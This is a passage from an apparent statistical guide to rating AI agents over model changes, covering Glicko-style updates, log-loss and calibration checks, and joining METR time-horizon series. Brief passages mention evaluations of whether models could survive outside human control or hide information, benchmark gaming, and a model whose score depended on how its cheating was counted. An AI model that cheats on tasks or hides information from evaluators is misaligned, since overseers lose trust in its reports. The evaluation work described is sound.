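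3.3 × (starting quarterback's rating − team's running average).

A substitute rated 20 below the team's average would therefore lower the team's rating by 66 points before his first game. If he kept the job, the running average would gradually move towards his level and the adjustment would shrink. This kept the forecast from counting the same change twice, because the team's results would by then reflect his play.

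FiveThirtyEight rated each football club at the start of a season by blending its previous season's rating with a rating inferred from its squad's market value. Market value served as the external measurement, much as benchmark scores do for a new model.

Quarterbacks often get injured or change teams, so forecasters can use many seasons of data to estimate how much a better one is worth. A company that has replaced its agent's model three times has much less data. The quarterback formula also adds the same number of points on every team. A fixed adjustment like this can be badly wrong for AI agents, because the gain from a new model can depend on the scaffold, as it did with DeepSeek's update.

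### METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR used its earlier assessment of GPT-5 as the starting point for assessing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had judged that GPT-5 and slightly better models were unlikely to be able to automate AI research or survive on their own outside human control. METR asked whether the new model was a small enough improvement over GPT-5 for that judgement to still apply.

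METR measured the new model's time horizon from scratch and got 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. It also checked other benchmark scores, two long tasks that people graded by hand, and a sample of the model's written reasoning. The results all suggested a mild improvement, and METR kept its earlier conclusion without computing a weighted average of the old and new estimates.

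The comparison between the two models was more precise than the measurement of either one. The 95% interval for the new model ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, but METR noted that errors in different measurements are highly correlated because the models attempt largely the same tasks. For example, when METR removed seven faulty tasks, both models' time horizons rose by about 28%, so the ratio between them hardly changed. From METR's 50% and 80% horizons, we estimate that doubling the time horizon corresponds to about 100 rating points for these models. On that scale, the improvement is about 24 points, while the interval for the new model's level extends roughly 110 points either way.

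Running both versions of an agent on the same tasks also cancels errors that affect both scores equally. If the old rating and the new test share an error, the rater should therefore add the paired difference to the old rating instead of averaging the old rating and the new score as if they were independent.

METR also asked whether anything besides ability had changed. OpenAI assured METR that training had not given the model an incentive to hide relevant information, and that METR knew of every technique that would drastically improve the model's performance. METR didn't verify these statements, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report. The assurances are best treated as evidence that the old assessment still applies, but they should carry less weight than a measurement.

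During the evaluation, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing. METR reported results collected after the warning, except where it explicitly referred to an earlier version. It also tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, in which the model's time horizon seemed to be less than an hour, although on a slightly different set of tasks. Carrying over the GPT-5 assessment therefore depended on testing the new model in a suitable scaffold.

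### Double counting and shared errors

Precision weighting gives too much confidence if the inputs share evidence. Suppose the rater adds a second benchmark index that also predicts 1620 ± 60. If the indices were independent, they would combine with the widened old rating to give 1596 ± 38, compared with 1579 ± 49 from one index. But two indices that use mostly the same benchmarks will mostly make the same errors. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has a deviation of

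60 × √((1 + ρ)/2).

With a correlation of 0.8 this is 57, so the second index adds almost nothing. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own method, where splitting one benchmark into two similar ones doubles its weight even though the questions are the same.

Double counting can also be less obvious. A rater might raise the expected change from 0 to +40 because the new model has better benchmark scores, then add a prediction based on those same scores. Another might use the old rating as a prior and include the games that produced it in the fit. Benchmark tasks may also be among the agent's rated tasks. The simplest safeguard is to list the results behind each input and use each result only once.

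Self-reported scores all err in the same direction. Donahue cites earlier work on 180 pairs of scores in which developers reported results about 1.1 percentage points higher than third parties did. That difference is small on one benchmark, but on the capability scale Donahue used, developer and third-party scores produced results 6 to 11 points apart. For comparison, the whole gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos was about 10 points. A rater should therefore use scores from the same kind of source to fit the line and make the prediction.

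Selective reporting is harder to correct. A developer that publishes results for five of 20 benchmarks may have chosen the five with the best scores. The rater can give more weight to benchmarks that an independent group runs on every major model, or lower the prediction by the average amount that the developer's earlier models fell short of their predictions.

### Benchmark-specific tuning

A developer may also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark, which raises the benchmark score more than the agent's ability on other work. A line fitted to models without such training will then overestimate the tuned model's ability.

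The outcome a rater wants to predict can have the same weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on those topics, even unintentionally.

However, an unusually high score on public tasks doesn't prove that a developer has tuned its model to them. Most of the difference between Opus 4.6's results on all tasks and on private tasks alone came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems. The model also did well on other optimisation problems. METR suspects the lower estimate on private tasks mainly shows how much a few tasks can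 move the estimate.

An inflated benchmark score distorts the rating less as the agent plays more games. In the example, the benchmark prediction has 66% of the weight before the agent plays any games, so an error of 50 points in the prediction would move the rating by 33. After 100 games, the prediction has 22% of the weight, and the same error would move the rating by 11. A rater who suspects tuning but can't estimate its effect can increase the prediction's deviation. Adding an independent uncertainty of 40 points raises that deviation from 60 to 72 and changes the final estimate from 1620 ± 28 to 1620 ± 29.

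Better outcome measurements would help raters test these conversions, but the measurements are becoming less reliable for the strongest systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

### Choosing the spread

The calculation depends on the spread the rater chooses for the change, so two raters with the same data could pick 45 and 150 and publish different ratings. But keeping the old deviation assumes a spread of zero, and resetting the rating assumes an unlimited one. For most changes, both assumptions are harder to defend than a rough estimate based on earlier changes.

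As with Glicko, the choice of spread matters less as results come in. With only the benchmark prediction, spreads of 45 and 150 give ratings of 1551 and 1604. After 100 games whose results imply a rating of 1640, the ratings are 1601 and 1630. If 400 games implied the same rating, they would be 1625 and 1637, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either.

A rater can reduce bias by writing down the spread, the expected change and the planned tests before seeing results. If a conclusion, such as whether the new agent is better than a competitor rated 1610, depends on the spread, the rater should publish the answer for two or three plausible spreads and play more games. An organisation's own records give a better estimate of the spread, but one based on ten past changes would still be uncertain by nearly a quarter, even if the rater had measured every change exactly.

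## Checking the updated estimates and using them in forecasts

The spread a rater chooses for a change is a guess until the rater checks it against changes that have already happened. To do this, the rater goes back to the start of the record and works forward, predicting each result from earlier results only, then scoring the prediction and updating the rating. The usual score is the *log loss*,

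loss = −(S ln P + (1 − S) ln(1 − P)),

where P is the predicted chance of a win and S is the result. Lower is better. A prediction of 50% costs 0.693 whoever wins. A prediction of 90% costs 0.105 after a win and 2.303 after a loss, so confident mistakes are expensive.

### Replaying past changes

At each known change to the agent, the rater makes three versions of the agent's rating. The first keeps the old rating and its deviation. The second resets the rating to the pool's average with a wide deviation. The third keeps the old rating but widens its deviation, to blend old and new evidence. The rater then uses all three to predict the same games.

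The table shows the expected average loss per game beyond that of a rater who knew the agent's true ability. It assumes that the old deviation is 25, changes have a spread of 80, ratings in the pool have a standard deviation of 200, and the opponents are as strong as the changed agent.

| Rule | First 20 games | First 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| Reset | 0.050 | 0.018 |
| Blend | 0.019 | 0.010 |

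Resetting the rating does badly at first because it discards a useful guess, but by 100 games it has caught up with keeping the old rating. The rater should therefore score about as many games as the agent usually plays before its next change.

The predictions must not use anything the rater learned later. This rules out opponents' ratings fitted to the whole record and retrospective methods such as Whole-History Rating. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) builds Elo ratings from public benchmark scores and takes this precaution with the benchmark weights, which for each month depend only on models available by then.

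The rater can also try several spreads and see which gives the lowest loss. That spread will look better than it is, because the rater chose it and scored it on the same changes. It is safer to leave out one change, choose the spread using the rest, test it on the omitted change, and repeat for every change. METR (2026) did something similar to compare ways of calculating time horizons, leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting a model's results on them. Giving every model's success curve the same slope predicted these results better than estimating a slope for each model. Raters with few past changes may likewise do better with one spread for each kind of change than with one for each agent.

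Detecting even a large difference between two rules takes many games. Suppose one rule catches a 100-point gain at once and another misses it completely. In even games, the first rule's loss is lower by 0.040 on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.28 per game, so it takes about 190 games for the average difference to reach two standard errors. Keeping and blending differ by less than this, so comparing them takes more games. The games should also come from many different changes, since 200 games after a single replacement show only how the rules handled that replacement.

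### Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill on eight data sets

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) compared rating systems by predicting the next game in this way. Their data came from online chess, Go, Scrabble, StarCraft and Hearthstone, from professional tennis and the board game Renju, and from votes on Chatbot Arena.

Tang and colleagues first tested whether a Bradley–Terry model with fixed strengths fits the data. They estimated ratings from some of the games, then fitted the model to the remaining games with those ratings as extra inputs. If the model were right, the extra inputs would improve the fit only by chance. The improvement was larger than chance would explain on all eight data sets, so they rejected the model. For Arena, they used different extra inputs.

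The evidence was weakest for Arena, with a p-value of 0.001 from about 1.5 million votes. With so many votes, even a small departure from the model can be statistically significant. The test also cannot show whether strengths changed or whether one number per player is too simple. However, Tang and colleagues report separate evidence that players' skills and the choice of opponents change over time.

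The next table gives Elo's average log loss and how far four other methods were above (+) or below (−) it. mElo gives each player several numbers, so it can represent cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. The pairwise method predicts each match from the two players' past results against each other.

| Data set | Elo's loss | Glicko | TrueSkill | mElo | Pairwise |
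|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 0.6039 | +0.0061 | −0.0044 | +0.0070 | +0.0649 |
| Chess | 0.6391 | −0.0042 | −0.0083 | −0.0004 | not tested |
| Tennis | 0.6242 | −0.0010 | −0.0033 | +0.0123 | +0.0578 |
| Scrabble | 0.6730 | +0.0036 | +0.0026 | +0.0057 | +0.0164 |
| StarCraft | 0.5713 | −0.0024 | +0.0115 | +0.0119 | +0.1040 |
| Go | 0.6443 | −0.0068 | −0.0122 | −0.0071 | not tested |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.6607 | −0.0005 | +0.0004 | +0.0004 | +0.0012 |
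| Hearthstone | 0.6898 | −0.0005 | −0.0004 | −0.0051 | −0.0045 |

One of the three simple systems had the lowest loss on every data set except Hearthstone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to how little data most players have. A method with more numbers to estimate can describe the games better, but it makes more errors while learning them. Hearthstone had only 27 competitors, with over 4,600 games each, which was enough data for the added complexity to help.

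Tang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for Elo's good results. Elo is a form of *online gradient descent*, so after each game it moves the ratings in the direction that would have reduced that game's loss. Over a long record, the average loss of such a method approaches that of the best fixed ratings chosen in hindsight, even if the games don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. This guarantee is less reassuring for an agent whose model was replaced halfway through the record. The best fixed rating for that agent blends its old and new strengths, so a rule could satisfy the guarantee and still adjust slowly to the replacement.

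### Why an average over all games can mislead

On the Arena data, Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill differ by less than 0.001. If an agent has improved by 100 points and the rater still predicts an even game, the extra loss per game is

0.64 × ln(0.64/0.5) + 0.36 × ln(0.36/0.5) ≈ 0.040.

If 2% of all games follow a change like this, missing every one of them adds only 0.0008 to the overall average. That is about the difference between Glicko and TrueSkill, so we cannot tell from the Arena figures which system handles changes best.

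An overall average can make the wrong rule look better. In evenly matched games against opponents with known ratings, routine noise in an Elo rating adds about 0.012 to the forecast loss per game at K = 32 and 0.001 at K = 4. The difference of about 0.010 applies to every game and far outweighs the 0.0008 from missed changes. The average would therefore favour K = 4, even though K = 32 catches up with a large jump much sooner. A rater who cares about changes should report the loss on the first games after each change separately.

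### Calibration

The rater should also check the rating's deviation. Intervals are *calibrated* if they contain later results at the stated rate. The check must also allow for the error in the later result. If the rating is 1620 with a deviation of 28, and 400 later games give a new estimate with a deviation of 17, the new estimate should fall within 1.96 × √(28² + 17²), or about 64 points, of the old one 95% of the time.

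As with log loss, interval coverage should be measured separately for checks that follow a change. Suppose a rater keeps the deviation at 25 when changes shift the true rating with a spread of 80. The 95% interval will then contain the new true rating only about 44% of the time. If 2% of checks follow a change and the rest are calibrated, overall coverage is still 94%, close enough to 95% to look fine.

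Counting misses is a slow way to find a problem, because even calibrated 95% intervals have a 7.5% chance of three or more misses in 20 changes. It is better to divide each error by its combined deviation, square the results and average them. If the deviations are the right size, the average should be about 1, and with 20 changes it will usually fall between about 0.5 and 1.7. An average of 4 would mean the deviations should have been twice as large.

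METR's January 2026 revision of its time horizons gives a small real example. METR lists old and new values for seven models, and six of the new values fall inside the old 95% intervals. The seventh, for a version of GPT-4, fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old lower limit of 4.0. One miss in seven is weak evidence of a problem, although misses should have been rarer than 5% because the old intervals allowed for an entirely new set of tasks and most of the tasks were the same.

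### New systems and new yardsticks

Forecasters often plot capability over time and extend the line. The line is meant to show how much systems have improved, but it can also move when the tasks, grading, testing software or statistical model change.

In January 2026 METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and those of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model had not changed.

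Mixing the two versions would distort a comparison between models. Opus 4.5's new value is 2.3 times GPT-5's old value of 138 minutes, but only 1.5 times GPT-5's new value.

The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because it lowered older models' time horizons and raised recent models'. METR had re-estimated fewer models, so the two trends do not use exactly the same set of models.

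METR's March 2026 correction changed only the statistical fit. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the old fit penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest tasks, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at an even greater length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

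Because of the shape of the fitted curve, a model's estimated time horizon can fall even when its results improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve was shallow partly to account for a few failures on very easy tasks, and it became steeper without them.

The measure has since changed again. In February 2026 METR (2026) described the 1.1 tasks as nearly saturated, and on 20 November Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the added tasks as far longer and more open-ended. In one task that depends on judgement, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Forecasters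 should not add results on such tasks to the older series without first linking the two sets of measurements.

Some ratings can change when someone adds a model or a benchmark, even for models nobody has retested. Hudson weights each benchmark by how far apart the ten best recent models score on it, how many recent models have been scored, and how new those models are, so the weights change when new models arrive. Hudson tied the published results to a snapshot from June 2026 and warned that a later one might give different results. Forecasters who use ratings like these should save a dated copy, because a history downloaded next year may not match what people saw this year.

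### Joining two series by overlap

To join an old series to a new one, we need some systems with values in both. For each of these m systems, we take the natural logarithm of the new value divided by the old one. The average of these logarithms is the estimated shift between the series, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √m. Ratings are already on a logarithmic scale, so for them we can subtract the old value from the new one instead.

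Estimates for the five most recent of METR's seven models rose by about 23% on average, with a standard error of about 7%, while those for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Averaging all seven gives a shift of about −4%, which is wrong for both groups. The systems measured both before and after a change should therefore cover the whole range of the series, and the shift may have to depend on the system's capability level.

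METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. To estimate the trend since 2019, it combined their old time horizons, unadjusted, with the new estimates and got the same doubling time as before, 196 days. If the new tasks would also have lowered those three models' time horizons, the trend on the new tasks is steeper than that.

An overlap can also separate the effects of two changes made at the same time. METR ran several models on the old tasks with the new software, which gives an intermediate value for each. The table shows time horizons in minutes for three of these models.

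| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |

The new software lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 7%, and the new tasks then raised it by 19%. Small effects like these are hard to distinguish from noise. On the old tasks, o3 scored significantly better with Vivaria than with Inspect, but on the new tasks its time horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 minutes with Inspect.

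If a company ships a new scaffold to its customers, any resulting gain is real progress in the product. But if an evaluator changes the scaffold it uses to test everybody's models, the same gain isn't evidence that the models improved. Suppose an old model is rated 1500 in the old scaffold and a new model is rated 1600 in the new one. If the old model reaches 1560 in the new scaffold, only 40 of the 100 points came from changing the model. Since a scaffold can help one model much more than another, it is better to run several old models in the new scaffold than just one.

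The overlap has to happen while the old systems are still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer public. The 14 include o1-preview and an early GPT-4, which METR had run on the new tasks with the old software before their developers withdrew them.

An overlap between benchmark tasks and real work would be harder to build. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. Some gap is unsurprising because real work is messier than METR's tasks. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted. If so, a constant shift cannot join the two series, and a forecast of benchmark results is a poor guide to what AI will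 do at work.

### What to record with each point

A forecaster can only separate these effects later if each point comes with enough detail:

- The exact model version and its safeguards. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to both the final model and a "railfree" version.
- The scaffold, its version and its prompts. METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks, so neighbouring points on its chart may come from different scaffolds.
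- The budget, meaning the limits on tokens and time, the reasoning setting and the number of runs per task.
- The version of the task set and the scoring rule. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats.
- The dates of the model's release, of the test and of the analysis. Two values for Opus 4.6 from the same runs differ because one came before the March correction.

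Keeping the result of every run also helps, because the forecaster can then recalculate the whole series after a correction. The forecaster also needs to allow for missing points. METR's tracker is not a complete record of the strongest models, and it still had no values for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 after its May 2026 update.

### Extrapolating from a recent change

The latest estimate strongly influences a forecast and is often the least certain. Suppose a company has rated its agent every two months for a year, giving seven ratings, and fits a straight line to them to predict the rating a year after the last one. An error of 50 points in the last rating moves the prediction by about 55 points.

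If every rating has a deviation of 25, measurement error gives the prediction a deviation of 44 points. If the developer replaced the model just before the last rating, widening that rating's deviation to 84 raises the prediction's deviation to 99. Weighting each rating by its precision when fitting the line reduces the prediction's deviation to 56. Testing the new system until its rating has a deviation of 28 reduces the prediction's deviation to 46, even without the weighting. These figures assume that the straight line continues and that ability never departs from it. Jumps in ability will add to the uncertainty.

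Adding the newest models can also change a published trend. Anthropic had estimated on its own index that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's November estimate was higher, at 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

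A short data series makes it hard to tell whether a trend has changed. Epoch AI checked whether progress sped up after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On the benchmark WeirdML V2, it had only about a year of data from before these models, too little to detect a change in trend reliably.

Uncertainty about the slope has a larger effect on longer forecasts. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time of time horizons since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. Over one year, growth would be 10.6-fold at the lower limit and 4.8-fold at the upper. One of the main developers of the method wrote in January 2026 that many people also overstate the precision of the time horizons themselves (METR, 2026).

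Errors that change every time horizon by the same factor don't change the slope of the trend, but they still shift the forecast. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower all the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. If time horizons double every four months, that factor moves the date at which models reach a given threshold by almost five months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.
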